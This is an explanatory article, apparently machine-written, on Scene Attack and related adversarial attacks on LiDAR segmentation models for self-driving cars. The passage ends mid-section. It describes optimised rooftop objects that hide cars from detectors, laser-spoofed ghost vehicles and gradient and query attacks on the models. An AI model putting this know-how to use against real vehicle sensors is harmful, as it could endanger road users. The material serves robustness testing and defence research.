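# Attacking LiDAR segmentation models with generated traffic scenes

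## LiDAR segmentation and what it means to attack it with a traffic scene

LiDAR segmentation is the task of giving every point in a laser scan a class label, such as car, road or building. Self-driving cars use it to work out which parts of their surroundings are vehicles. The models are neural networks trained on correctly labelled scans, and they can fail on scans unlike the ones they learned from. One way to find such failures is to generate traffic scenes that cause them. A program places vehicles on a simulated road, computes the scan that a sensor would record there, runs the segmentation model on it, and keeps rearranging the vehicles until the model mislabels many points. In *Semantically Adversarial Scenario Generation with Explicit Knowledge Guidance*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2021) call their version Scene Attack, which also requires the vehicles to follow a few traffic rules.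 They tested it on four published segmentation models.

### The scan and the range map

A LiDAR sensor sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes. The delay gives the distance to whatever the pulse hit (about 67 nanoseconds for a surface 10 metres away), and the distance and the laser's direction together give the position of that point. A common design for cars stacks several dozen lasers at fixed vertical angles and spins them around an upright axis. One full turn produces a LiDAR scan, or point cloud, which is a set of points in three dimensions. Each point lies on the first surface in the path of its ray, so a scan of a car contains only the sides that face the sensor, and a car behind a lorry may contribute no points.

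Ding and colleagues gave their simulated sensor the settings of SemanticKITTI, the public dataset of labelled driving scans on which all four models had trained. The sensor has 64 beams, the highest pointing 2 degrees above the horizontal and the lowest 25 degrees below it, and it fires in 2,048 horizontal directions per turn. That makes 131,072 rays, which is also the largest number of points one scan can hold. (The paper speaks of LiDAR scenes with "millions of points", which is more than its own settings allow for a single turn.)

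Since the rays leave at fixed angles, the scan also fits into a grid with a row for each beam, a column for each horizontal direction and a distance in each cell. This is the range map. Take a point with coordinates $x$ (forward), $y$ (left) and $z$ (up), all measured from the sensor. Its place in the grid follows from

$$t=\sqrt{x^2+y^2+z^2},\qquad \theta=\arctan\frac{z}{\sqrt{x^2+y^2}},\qquad \phi=\operatorname{atan2}(y,x).$$

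The vertical angle $\theta$ determines the row, the horizontal angle $\phi$ determines the column, and the cell stores the distance $t$. A point 10 m ahead, 2 m to the left and 1.2 m below the sensor has $\theta=-6.7°$, $\phi=11.3°$ and $t=10.27$ m. It lands in row 20, counting from zero at the top beam, and column 64, counting from zero at straight ahead.

The point's position can be recovered from the same three numbers, apart from a small rounding of the angles. The grid loses any second point that falls into an occupied cell. Neighbouring columns can also hold points that are far apart in space, such as the edge of a car and the wall 30 m behind it. But the grid lets a model treat the scan much like a picture. One of the four models that Scene Attack targets does this, while the others work on the points themselves or on grids of other shapes.

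### Scoring the labels

Segmentation models usually distinguish many classes. Ding and colleagues cared only about vehicles, so they merged all the other labels into one class, non-vehicle. Every point then falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a vehicle point that the model labels as vehicle, a false negative (FN) is a vehicle point that it misses, and a false positive (FP) is some other point that it wrongly calls vehicle. The remaining points are non-vehicle in truth and in the prediction. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

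$$\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

Suppose a scan contains 1,000 vehicle points. The model finds 900 of them, misses 100, and wrongly labels 50 other points as vehicle. The IoU is 900 / (900 + 50 + 100) = 900 / 1,050 = 0.857. In a scan of 100,000 points, the model has labelled 99.85% correctly, but this is a poor measure of how well it finds vehicles, because most of the points are road, buildings and vegetation. The IoU ignores correctly labelled non-vehicle points. Segmentation papers more often report the mean IoU over all classes (mIoU), which is not directly comparable with the vehicle IoU of Scene Attack.

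The formula counts points, and a near car has many more points than a far one. With 64 beams over 27 degrees and 2,048 columns over a full circle, the spacing is about 0.42 degrees between beams and 0.18 degrees between columns. At 10 m, the gaps are 7.4 cm vertically and 3.1 cm horizontally, so the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high catches about 59 columns and 20 rows, or roughly 1,200 points. At 40 m both gaps are four times as wide, and the same car returns about 75 points. The number of points falls with the square of the distance, so one car at 10 m counts as much in the IoU as sixteen cars at 40 m.

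This can make the score a poor guide to how many vehicles a model has missed. Suppose a scan contains one car at 10 m, with 1,200 points, and five at 40 m, with 75 points each, and no car hides another. The scan then has 1,575 vehicle points. A model that labels the near car perfectly and misses the other five has an IoU of 1,200 / 1,575 = 0.76. A model that labels the five distant cars perfectly but only half the points on the near one scores 0.62, although it detects every vehicle. This weighting makes some sense for a car about to brake, since the nearest vehicle usually matters most, but it is harder to defend on a motorway, where a driver needs to know about a stationary car well before reaching it.

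### Small shifts and changed scenes

An adversarial input is one that somebody has searched for because it makes a model fail. In the classic form, the search starts from an input that the model handles well and alters it very slightly. For a scan $S$, a bounded perturbation moves each point by a small amount $\delta$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L_P(S+\delta)\quad\text{with no point moving further than }\epsilon.$$

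Here $L_P$ is the loss of the segmentation model $P$, which grows as the model's labels get worse. Ding and colleagues used such an attack for comparison and called it Point Attack. They set the cap $\epsilon$ at 0.01, which is one centimetre if the coordinates are in metres (the paper gives no unit). The bound is appealing because it leaves the correct labels unchanged. A point on a bumper is still on the bumper after moving a centimetre, so if the model's label for it changes, the model is wrong.

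But it is hard to say what event on a road would shift thousands of points in just this pattern. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* that a sensor may be unable to produce an arbitrarily edited point cloud, because its lasers fire at fixed angles and each ray stops at the first surface. An attacker who can rewrite the data inside the car's computer could still feed it such a scan, but traffic could not produce one. The search is also very large, because 131,072 points have 393,216 coordinates.

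Scene Attack changes the scene and leaves the sensor data to follow from it. Write $x$ for the layout (the roads, the lanes and the vehicles' positions and headings), $B$ for the fixed surroundings, and $R(x,B)$ for the scan that the simulated sensor records. The search is now

$$\max_{x}\; L_P\big(R(x,B)\big)\quad\text{with }x\text{ obeying the traffic rules.}$$

The resulting scan may differ from the starting one by many metres at thousands of points, but everything in it can still be ordinary, with cars that have normal shapes and point along their lanes. The correct labels are still available because the simulator records which rays hit a generated vehicle. The search is also much smaller, because two coordinates and a heading describe a vehicle on a flat road, so twenty vehicles need sixty numbers.

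Dropping the bound makes a fall in IoU harder to interpret. When a one-centimetre shift lowers the IoU, the model has become worse at the same cars, whereas a new layout may lower it simply by containing harder cars. Suppose a model always labels 95% of the points correctly on a car at 10 m and 50% on a car at 40 m, with no false positives. On a scene with one car at each distance, its IoU is 0.92. If the near car is moved out to 40 m, the IoU drops to 0.50, even though the model does exactly as well at each distance as before. A search that can move vehicles could find this drop without revealing anything new about the model. Interpreting a fall in IoU under Scene Attack therefore requires working out how much of it comes from distance and from cars hiding one another, and how much from arrangements that confuse the model for some other reason.

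### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the loss. The attacker can then change the input in the direction that increases the loss fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and has to learn by trial and error. Ding and colleagues chose the black-box setting, reasoning that outsiders usually can't access a segmentation model's parameters.

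That reason is weak for a company testing its own model, but a second reason applies even to someone who has all the weights. Tu and colleagues attacked a detector, PIXOR, that first sorts the points into a grid of occupied and empty cells. Moving a point slightly within its cell doesn't change the grid, so no useful gradient reaches the point cloud. They used a genetic algorithm instead. It keeps the best candidate from each round and builds replacements by mixing the parameters of pairs of earlier candidates, favouring the more harmful ones as parents. It then adds random noise to some of the results. This method needs only a score for each candidate, so it works even when the model provides no useful gradient.

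Transfer is the effect that an input built against one model has on another. An attacker with no access to the target might build a scene against a public model and hope that it transfers. Transfer also gives a tester some indication of whether a failure belongs to one network or to a wider family of them. Tu and colleagues found that transfer can be uneven. They trained two copies of PIXOR that differed only in their random seed. Objects built against one copy succeeded against the other 53.9% of the time in one direction and 73.5% in the other, while success on the copy they were built for was 77.3% and 72.1%. Between PIXOR and PointPillar, a detector that groups points into vertical columns, the success rate in one direction was just 8.2%. Attacks seem to transfer better between models that treat their input similarly, though a handful of detectors is thin evidence for a general rule.

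### From one strange object to the arrangement of traffic

Those percentages refer to an object on a car roof. Tu and colleagues wanted to hide a car from a detector, a model that draws a box around each vehicle and gives each box a confidence score. They started with a simple shape, such as a sphere, whose surface was a mesh of small triangles. Their program placed the shape on the roofs of cars in real scans from the KITTI dataset, traced which laser rays would hit it, and added the resulting points to the scan. It then moved the corners of the triangles to lower the confidence of every box that overlapped the car. Limits on size and a penalty on roughness kept the shape physically possible to build.

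The team wanted a single rooftop object that would hide any car, and used 6,864 vehicles for training and 6,544 for validation. The object hid the car carrying it about 80% of the time. A car counted as hidden if no predicted box reached an IoU of 0.7 with its true box. This IoU compares the areas of the two boxes seen from above, not two sets of points. A random object on the roof reduced detection only slightly. Adding random rooftop objects to the training data made the detector miss far fewer cars with unusual cargo.

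Other attacks alter the sensor's measurements. According to Ding and colleagues, Sun and colleagues showed in 2020 that adding a small number of points is enough to create a ghost vehicle. An attacker can add these points by aiming a laser device at the sensor, although Tu and colleagues noted that such devices are awkward to set up and that it is hard to keep the false points consistent while the sensor moves. The roof object and ghost vehicle attacks each change a single object. Scene Attack changes how the vehicles are positioned relative to one another, without altering any individual object.

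Scene Attack also belongs to a much larger effort to generate dangerous driving situations, which *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews. Wenhao Ding is the first author of both the survey and the Scene Attack paper. The survey notes that collisions are rare, so recorded traffic contains few of the moments that would test a system hardest. Data-driven methods replay recordings or learn to imitate them, so they also produce few such moments. Adversarial methods use the tested system's responses to search for failures, which is quicker but can produce scenes that break traffic rules or physical laws. Knowledge-based methods use expert rules to prevent this. The survey classes Scene Attack as knowledge-based, though its search is also adversarial. A segmentation model processes one scan at a time, so a static scene is enough to test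 it, whereas testing a planning system would require moving vehicles.

Scene Attack appears under several titles. Wenhao Ding posted the first version on 8 June 2021 as *Semantically Controllable Scene Generation with Guidance of Explicit Knowledge*, a submission to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and five revisions followed, the last in July 2023. *Semantically Controllable Generation of Physical Scenes with Explicit Knowledge* has nearly the same abstract as that first version. The website of another conference, ICML, lists *Semantically Adversarial Scene Generation with Explicit Knowledge Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, with an abstract that matches the later text. The early abstract presents a way of controlling generated scenes, with the attack as an application, while the later one opens with the safety of self-driving cars. All of them describe one line of work, so they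 are not independent confirmations.

This approach lets a tester find failures that can happen without an attacker. Rooftop objects can also appear without one, since people do strap canoes and furniture to their cars, as Tu and colleagues observed. But random objects had only a small effect, which suggests that the full failure depends on a shape somebody has optimised. An awkward arrangement of ordinary cars can occur in normal traffic, and protecting the sensor from tampering would not prevent it. The tester can also tell an engineer which cars, lanes and distances were involved, rebuild the scene with small variations, and check whether a new version of the model still fails.

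The search does not measure how often such an arrangement occurs on real roads. A layout can obey every rule and still be too rare for any driver to meet in a lifetime, and estimating its frequency would require a model of how likely different layouts are. Simulated scans also differ from real ones. Ding and colleagues wrote that more realistic simulation and sensor models could narrow that gap, but they did not explore this. A failure found this way is best treated as a candidate until it is confirmed with real cars and a real sensor.

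## Choosing the segmentation models to test

To label a point in a scan, a neural network has to relate it to its surroundings. The four models that Ding and colleagues attacked do this differently. PointNet++ groups raw points, SqueezeSegV3 uses the range map, PolarSeg lays a circular grid over the ground, and Cylinder3D divides the space around the sensor into three-dimensional cells. A traffic layout can be hard to handle in one of these representations but not in another, so testing all four gives more clues about why a model fails than testing four versions of one design. However, the models date from 2017 to 2020, and newer models have surpassed their benchmark scores.

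### The shared training data

All four models were trained on SemanticKITTI, which labels every point in the laser scans of the KITTI dataset. *PolarNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports 43,551 scans from 22 sequences recorded in German cities, with an average of 104,452 points per scan. The benchmark scores 19 classes. Researchers train on ten of the sequences, tune on an eleventh, and upload their predictions for the other eleven to a server for scoring.

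The mIoU gives every class equal weight, so motorcyclists count as much as cars or road, despite making up only 0.004% of the training points. A model that misses every motorcyclist can lose up to 5.3 points of mIoU (one nineteenth of 100) without being any worse at labelling cars. For a test that concerns only vehicles, the IoU of the class "car" is more useful.

### PointNet++

PointNet++ takes the points as a plain list of coordinates. Its predecessor, PointNet, runs each point through the same small neural network, which turns the coordinates into a longer vector of numbers called features. PointNet then takes the largest value of each feature over all the points, a step called max pooling, to summarize the whole scan. A point's label depends only on its own features and this summary, so PointNet does not use local structure.

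*PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) applies the same procedure to small regions instead. The network samples some of the points as centres, groups the points around them into overlapping regions, and runs a small PointNet on each region. The centres and their new features form the input to the next round, which uses larger regions. After a few rounds only a few points remain, each with features that describe a wide area. Segmentation needs a label for every original point, so the network then works back through the rounds. For each round, it gives every point a weighted average of the features of its nearest retained neighbours and combines this with the features the point had before.

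The number of points in a region depends on how far away it is and what stands in front of it. Qi and colleagues noted that networks trained on evenly spaced points do much worse when the density varies, and they designed layers that combine several scales to counter this. A car mostly hidden behind another leaves only a small patch of points, which should still be harder to recognise than a whole side. In dense traffic, a region can also include parts of two cars, but this should do little harm because both are vehicles. A region that mixes a car with a hedge or a wall seems more likely to produce wrong labels. These expectations are based on the design and have not been confirmed by measurements.

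### SqueezeSegV3

SqueezeSegV3 applies 2D convolution to the range map. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the map and computes a weighted sum of the cells under it at each position. Networks for photographs use the same filter everywhere, which makes sense because an object can appear anywhere in a picture. But Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *SqueezeSegV3*, found that the features of range maps change drastically from one part of the map to another, so many filters are useful only in certain regions. The bottom rows, for example, mostly contain road a few metres from the car, while the top rows contain distant traffic, buildings and trees. SqueezeSegV3 therefore varies its filter weights with the position and the input.

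Zhang and colleagues blamed part of the weakness of range-map models on neighbouring cells whose points are far apart in space, since a network can easily give them the same label. A crowded scene contains many such neighbours, because every car has something further away behind it. SqueezeSegV3 would probably make errors along the outlines of cars, such as labelling a strip of wall as part of the car in front of it. Its varying filters could be a second weak point, because training fits them to the places where vehicles usually appear in German streets, and a generated layout could fill other parts of the map with vehicles.

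### PolarSeg

Zhang and colleagues called their model PolarNet and its code PolarSeg. The model divides the ground around the sensor into cells by distance and direction, like a dartboard. On SemanticKITTI, the grid has 480 rings between 3 and 50 m and 360 directions, so each cell is about 10 cm deep and one degree wide, which is 17 cm at a distance of 10 m and 70 cm at 40 m. This suits a laser scan, in which the points also spread out with distance. Square cells of a constant size would contain too many points near the sensor and hardly any far from it.

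A small PointNet turns all the points in a cell, at every height, into one vector. A 2D convolutional network then processes the grid, with the first and last directions joined so that the filters wrap around the full circle. The network predicts a label for each of 32 height slices in every cell, and each point takes the label of its slice.

Zhang and colleagues trained four networks on three forms of input each to find out how much the form matters. On the validation scans, the polar grid scored 7.8 to 12 points of mIoU higher than the range map. It also scored higher than a square grid seen from above for three of the networks, and 0.4 points lower for the fourth. None of the four had the varying filters of SqueezeSegV3, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two victim models is better.

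Points in the same slice receive the same label, even if one lies on a tyre and another on the road. Zhang and colleagues measured the resulting error by giving each slice the most common true label among its points, which produced an mIoU of 98.5%. The grid therefore accounts for only 1.5 points of lost mIoU on ordinary scans. If an attack lowers the score much further, either its scenes mix vehicles with other things far more than normal traffic does, or the network is making mistakes that the grid doesn't cause.

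Crowding alone shouldn't cause much harmful mixing, since two cars in one cell share the label "vehicle". Occlusion is more likely to cause problems. A car near the sensor leaves a wedge of empty cells behind it, and a second car in that wedge may have only a corner or a piece of roof visible, filling just a few cells. PolarSeg also moves any point beyond 50 m into the nearest cell of the grid, so a distant queue of cars would collapse into the outermost ring. These are again inferences from the design.

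### Cylinder3D

Cylinder3D keeps height as a third dimension throughout. *Cylindrical and Asymmetrical 3D Convolution Networks for LiDAR Segmentation* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used the same numbers of divisions as PolarSeg: 480 by distance, 360 by direction and 32 by height. According to *Point-to-Voxel Knowledge Distillation for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a small network first computes features for each point, and max pooling merges the features of points in the same cell. A 3D convolutional network then processes the cells, and a last step refines the labels of individual points.

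The convolution uses pairs of flat filters that emphasise the horizontal and vertical directions, because cars, lorries and buses are roughly box-shaped. The last step combines each point's features from before and after the convolution, so that two points in one cell can receive different labels. Zhu and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured the mIoU on the validation scans. It was 58.1 with ordinary cubic cells and rose to 61.0 with cylindrical cells, 63.8 with the flat filters, 65.2 with a component that gathers wider context, and 65.9 with the last step. That final gain of 0.7 is consistent with the finding that mixed cells lower PolarSeg's score only slightly.

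This design should handle a car under a tree or a road sign best, because the two objects fall into different cells from the start. Its filters may still work less well at a crowded junction, where many cars show only a corner or a strip of roof rather than a box shape. PolarSeg and Cylinder3D divide the ground in the same way, so scenes built against one might also transfer fairly well to the other, if the pattern Tu and colleagues saw among detectors holds here.

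### Clean scores and the set-up of Scene Attack

The table gives the scores of the four models on the SemanticKITTI test set, before any attack.

| Model | Form of the scan | Car IoU (%) | mIoU (%) | Where the scores appear | Weights in Scene Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | Raw points | 53.7 | 20.1 | Zhang and colleagues | Ding and colleagues' own training |
| SqueezeSegV3 | Range map | 92.5 | 55.9 | Zhu and colleagues | From the model's authors |
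| PolarSeg | Polar grid from above | 93.8 | 54.3 | Zhang and colleagues | From the model's authors |
| Cylinder3D | Cylindrical 3D cells | 97.1 | 67.8 | Zhu and colleagues | From the model's authors |

Apart from PointNet++, the models are much closer on cars than on the full set of classes. Cylinder3D leads SqueezeSegV3 by 11.9 points of mIoU but by only 4.6 points on cars, and PolarSeg beats SqueezeSegV3 on cars despite its lower mIoU. Small gaps deserve little weight because, as Zhu and colleagues warned, the published results in their comparison include extras such as post-processing and averaging over flipped and rotated copies of a scan. The size of a reported gain also depends on which model is used for comparison. Xu and colleagues reported a gain of at least 3.7 points over all earlier published methods, which is exactly their lead over a range-map model called RangeNet++. Their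 lead over PolarSeg, which appeared online the month before, is 1.6 points.

Ding and colleagues chose PointNet++ because so many later models build on it, though they acknowledged that it does poorly on SemanticKITTI. They trained it themselves on the original split of the data. Its benchmark score poorly predicted its performance in their simulator, where it still had a vehicle IoU of about 0.95 on scans with small point shifts aimed at other models. Anyone repeating the test should first measure each model on unattacked simulated scenes as a baseline.

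Ding and colleagues described merging labels into vehicle and non-vehicle only for the three models with ready-made weights, but the vehicle IoU requires it for PointNet++ too. SemanticKITTI has separate classes for cars, trucks and other vehicles, so a tester also has to decide which of them count as vehicles. If a model labels a van as a truck, that is a miss when only "car" counts but correct when all three classes do. The choice could matter a lot for Cylinder3D, which scored 97.1 on cars but only 59.0 on trucks and 58.6 on other vehicles.

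The name of a model doesn't identify its weights either. Ding and colleagues cited an earlier preprint of Cylinder3D than the one with the scores above. A public reimplementation on GitHub, titled *Cylindrical and Asymmetrical 3D Convolution Networks for LiDAR Segmentation* after the paper, reaches an mIoU of 63.1 on the validation scans instead of 65.9. Its developers attribute the gap to a shorter training run and the lack of point-wise refinement. With an extra form of data augmentation, the same code reaches 67.0. A failure in one of these versions may be absent from another, so a test report should specify the exact weights.

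### Newer models

Cylinder3D ranked first on SemanticKITTI when it came out. It had dropped to fifth by the time of *Analysis of LiDAR Configurations on Off-road Semantic Segmentation Performance* (2023), but *NUC-Net* (2025) still uses a modified version of its network, with an added branch for individual points.

*RaSFNet* (2026) cites some of the later models. HARP-NeXt (2025) combines the range map with single points, and PC-BEV combines polar and square grids seen from above. Another paper, from 2026, applies a plain vision transformer, a type of network first developed for images, to driving scans. The older forms are therefore still in use, often in combination. A combined model might resist some harmful layouts, because a layout that is confusing in one view can be clear in the other. But both views come from the same scan, so a car that the laser never reached is missing from both.

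Ding and colleagues tested no model newer than Cylinder3D, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models share its failures. A carmaker should test the model that its cars will run. For research, one current model of each form would be a better set of targets than the original four. Researchers should choose models with public weights and check their benchmark ranks on the day they choose.

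### Connecting a model to an attack

Swapping in a newer model takes work, because the code for an attack usually depends on one model and its software. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a framework that keeps the model in its own software environment, where the attack program sends it requests over HTTP. There are three endpoints: /info returns facts such as the number of classes and the input size, /forward takes a scan and returns the model's predictions, and /gradient returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. To connect a new model, the user writes one function that loads the model and its loss. A separate adapter reads the dataset.

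A black-box attack needs only /forward, while a white-box attack also uses /gradient. For segmentation, the white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the range map $Y$ in small steps:

$$Y^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(Y^{t}+\alpha\,\mathcal{N}\big(\nabla L(Y^{t})\big)\Big).$$

$L$ is the segmentation loss, $\mathcal{N}$ rescales its gradient to a standard size, and $\alpha$ is the step length. If the result is further than $\epsilon$ from the original map, $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ pulls it back to the limit. Gkillas and colleagues measured this distance in two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any value, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their map has 64 × 1,024 cells, so an $\ell_2$ limit of 6, spread evenly, allows a change of only 0.023 per cell.

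The black-box attack, Square Attack, changes randomly chosen square patches of the map and needs no gradient. Gkillas and colleagues allowed it 1,000 queries. PolarSeg, a fast model, took 0.062 seconds per scan on the hardware used in its paper, so 1,000 queries would take about a minute.

Gkillas and colleagues tested three range-map models, LENet, CENet and FIDNet, on SemanticKITTI. PGD reduced LENet's mIoU from 64.7 to 50.1, 46.9 and 41.7 under $\ell_2$ limits of 3, 6 and 9, and to 43.9, 38.3 and 34.7 under $\ell_\infty$ limits of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 6, CENet fell from 61.7 to 44.3 and FIDNet from 60.8 to 44.1, so all three models lost between 16.7 and 17.8 points at that limit. This suggests that range-map models share a weakness, but we can't tell from three similar networks whether other types have it too. The scores before the attack aren't comparable with those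 of the four older models, because Gkillas and colleagues divided the dataset differently and tested on sequences 06 to 08.

Square Attack lowered LENet's score to 19.5 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, while PGD lowered it only to 38.3 with the same limit. This is odd, since an attacker with gradients has strictly more information. Gkillas and colleagues described white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk but didn't explain the difference. The step length may be part of the reason. PGD took 40 steps of $\epsilon/40$ from the original map, so a value could reach the limit only if all 40 steps pushed it in the same direction. Longer steps or several random starting points might have done more damage. The PGD scores therefore can't be used to estimate how low the model's score would fall in the worst case.

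LiDAR-SHIELD also attacks detectors, and how a detector represents the scan made a large difference. When PGD could move each point by up to 10 cm, PointPillars, which uses vertical columns, kept 10.6% of its original detection score on KITTI, while SECOND, which uses 3D cells, kept 65.5%. Similarly, PolarSeg uses columns and Cylinder3D uses 3D cells. It would be worth testing whether Cylinder3D is also more robust than PolarSeg, though one pair of detectors is weak evidence that it is.

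The attacks on segmentation in LiDAR-SHIELD shift values in the range map, and those on detection move, remove or add points. None of them rearranges traffic. Scene Attack could still use the same connection to a model, since its search needs only the predictions from /forward. The tester would have to add a program that turns each layout into a scan, and get a new set of labels for each layout from the simulator. PGD and Square Attack compare every altered map with the labels of the original scan, but those labels are wrong once a car has moved to another lane, and a model that finds the car in its new place would get a lower score.

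## Learning to generate traffic layouts

If each vehicle is described by three numbers, a quiet road with three vehicles takes 9 numbers and a busy junction with thirty takes 90. Ordinary neural networks read and return vectors of a fixed length, so they are poorly suited to such data. Ding and colleagues wanted a network that could produce any number of vehicles from a fixed-length latent code, because a search is easier when it has a fixed number of variables to adjust. They also needed a representation of the scene in which a program could find a particular lane or vehicle and check it against the traffic rules.

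### Ways to write down a scene

The simplest way to represent a layout is a vector with a fixed number of object slots. Ding and colleagues tested this on a toy problem, generating pictures of coloured boxes on plates. With two plates, eight boxes and six properties per object, the vector had 60 numbers, and every picture the trained network generated had exactly two plates and eight boxes. A designer can add spare slots and mark unused ones as empty so that the number of objects can vary, but must then guess the size of the largest scene in advance. The network also has to learn that swapping two cars between slots leaves the scene unchanged.

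A model can also add one object after another. *SceneGen* (2021) starts from a detailed map and the state of the self-driving car, and then inserts the other road users one at a time. For each one it draws a class, a position, a bounding box and a velocity from probability distributions. Models of this kind are called autoregressive, and they write the probability of a whole scene $x$ as a product in which each item depends on the items before it:

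$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The number of vehicles can now vary, since the model can stop at any point. However, no element of the sequence represents a lane or a group of cars, so there is no obvious way to apply a rule about "all vehicles in this lane". Ding and colleagues objected that generators that learn only from data, including this one, can't satisfy specific constraints.

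A grammar builds the scene by applying replacement rules. For traffic, one rule might replace "road" with two lanes, and another might replace "lane" with a vehicle and a shorter piece of lane. The network generates the list of rules to apply. For the toy problem, Ding and colleagues used nine rules and limited the list to 20 steps, which also limits the size of the scene. They had to extend the original method because it handled only discrete choices, such as the parts of a molecule, and not continuous values such as position and colour.

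A graph represents each object as a node and can link any two nodes. It is the most general of these forms, but twenty vehicles already have 190 possible links. Ding and colleagues judged graphs too complicated for describing a hierarchy and too slow to generate.

The method represents a traffic layout as a tree, a graph in which every node except the top one has exactly one parent. A road contains lanes and a lane contains vehicles, so the tree matches the way people describe the scene, and a program can visit the nodes from the top down. However, vehicles in different branches have no direct link. Two cars side by side in opposite lanes are connected only through the road node. Yet one may hide the other from the sensor, which greatly affects segmentation.

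A more recent alternative, developed after *Scene Attack*, is to describe scenes in computer code. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios* presents ScenGE, a framework in which a large language model uses traffic regulations and accident records to propose a road user that behaves dangerously. The framework then specifies the scenario in executable code. Code can describe almost any scene, but a search can't adjust it in small steps, as it could a short vector of numbers, unless someone picks out the parameters to vary.

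### Dividing the road into four

The tree comes from repeatedly cutting up the area. Ding and colleagues introduced the idea with a stick. A cut at ratio $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, turns a piece of length $w$ into two pieces:

$$w_1=\alpha w,\qquad w_2=(1-\alpha)w.$$

Each piece of the stick can be cut again, and the pieces always add up to the original length. On a flat area, one cut along each axis gives four rectangles. In the main text of the paper, a rectangle with more than one object gets a dividing node with four children. A rectangle with one object gets a node for that object, an empty one gets a placeholder, and neither rectangle is divided further.

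The traffic version has five types of node. R is the road and has two children. L is a lane with a width and direction. Q divides an area into four, V is a vehicle with a position and heading, and E is empty.

As an example, suppose a straight road is 40 m long and 7 m wide, with positions given in metres from its south-west corner. The southern lane runs east and has car A at (6, 1.5) and car B at (14, 1.6). The northern lane runs west and has car C at (30, 5.0). Suppose also that each lane node has four children and every cut falls in the middle. The eastbound lane is then split at 20 m lengthwise and 1.75 m across. Cars A and B both fall into the south-west quarter, so it becomes a Q node, and the next cut, at 10 m, separates them. Car C is alone in its quarter of the westbound lane, so that quarter needs no further cut.

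```
R  road
├── L  eastbound lane
│   ├── Q  south-west quarter
│   │   ├── V  car A at (6, 1.5), facing east
│   │   ├── V  car B at (14, 1.6), facing east
│   │   ├── E
│   │   └── E
│   ├── E
│   ├── E
│   └── E
└── L  westbound lane
    ├── V  car C at (30, 5.0), facing west
    ├── E
    ├── E
    └── E
```

A program rebuilds the layout by reading the tree from the top. The R node sets out the road, the L nodes divide it into lanes, and the Q node divides one quarter again. Each V node places a car, and each E node ends a branch. The V nodes store the three cars' positions, so the program puts the cars back exactly where they were.

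Adding a fourth car at (12, 5.5), in the north-west quarter of the westbound lane, turns one E node into a V node and changes nothing else. If the new car were in the same quarter as car C, that quarter's V node would become a Q node with four children. In both cases, the change stays within one branch.

In the paper's appendix, a Q node instead both divides the area and places a vehicle. Car A would then belong to the Q node itself, and its children would be car B and three E nodes. The appendix gives Q nodes the same double role in the toy problem, where they place boxes, so the code probably works this way. This also fits the traffic version's property vector, which has three numbers per node. A vehicle's two coordinates and heading take up all three, leaving no room for separate cutting ratios. The cut probably either runs through the vehicle's position or always falls in the middle.

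One layout can have several trees. Moving a cut by a few metres can put two cars in the same rectangle or in different ones, and if Q nodes hold vehicles, either car A or car B could be the parent. Anyone who rebuilds the method therefore needs one fixed convention in the program that prepares the training data, or the network will be trained on the same traffic written in several ways. With cuts in the middle, moving a car from 9.9 m to 10.1 m also puts it in a different rectangle, so two nearly identical layouts can have different trees.

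It is also unclear from the description how the tree represents intersections. An R node has two children, which suits a two-lane road, but an intersection involves at least two roads. One R node could have two others beneath it, though this is unconfirmed.

### From a tree to a latent code

An auto-encoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short latent code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code. On its own, this training gives no assurance about codes that lie between those of the training examples, and they may decode to nonsense. A variational auto-encoder (VAE) adds noise to address this. For each coordinate $k$ of the code, the encoder returns a mean $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$, and the program draws

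$$z_k=\mu_k+\sigma_k\varepsilon_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder therefore trains on a small cloud of codes around each example, and neighbouring codes tend to produce similar outputs. The training also pulls all the clouds towards one standard bell curve. After training, a user can throw the encoder away, draw a new code from that curve and decode it into a new scene.

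The T-VAE of Ding and colleagues handles trees with one encoder and one decoder for each node type, which it reuses wherever that type occurs. A scene with thirty cars therefore needs the same number of network weights as a scene with three.

Encoding runs from the bottom of the tree to the top. Each node has a property vector $g$, with its own position or direction, and a feature vector $f$, which also summarises everything below it. For a node of type $m$ with four children,

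$$f=E_m\big([f_1,f_2,f_3,f_4,g]\big).$$

With 64 features and 3 properties, the encoder $E_m$ takes $4\times64+3=259$ numbers and returns 64. In the example, the V encoder first turns cars A and B into 64 numbers each. The Q encoder combines these with the vectors of the two empty quarters and its own properties. The result goes to the encoder of the eastbound lane, and the R encoder then combines the two lanes. Another small network, the sampler, turns the road's 64 features into 32 means and 32 spreads, from which the program draws the latent code.

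Decoding runs the other way. A decoder $D_m$ takes a node's features and returns its properties together with a feature vector for each child:

$$[\hat f_1,\hat f_2,\hat f_3,\hat f_4,\hat g]=D_m(\hat f).$$

The hats mark values that the network has generated. Before a child can expand further, a classifier uses the child's features to assign a probability to each node type, which determines the decoder to use. If the predicted type is Q, the branch continues with four more children, and if it is V or E, the branch ends.

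The code has 32 numbers however many cars the tree contains. Nine numbers are enough to describe the cars on the three-car road directly, so the T-VAE does not compress that scene. For thirty cars, it replaces 90 numbers with 32. This is possible only if real traffic has regularities the network can learn, such as cars pointing along their lanes, and the code will still lose some detail.

### What the training rewards

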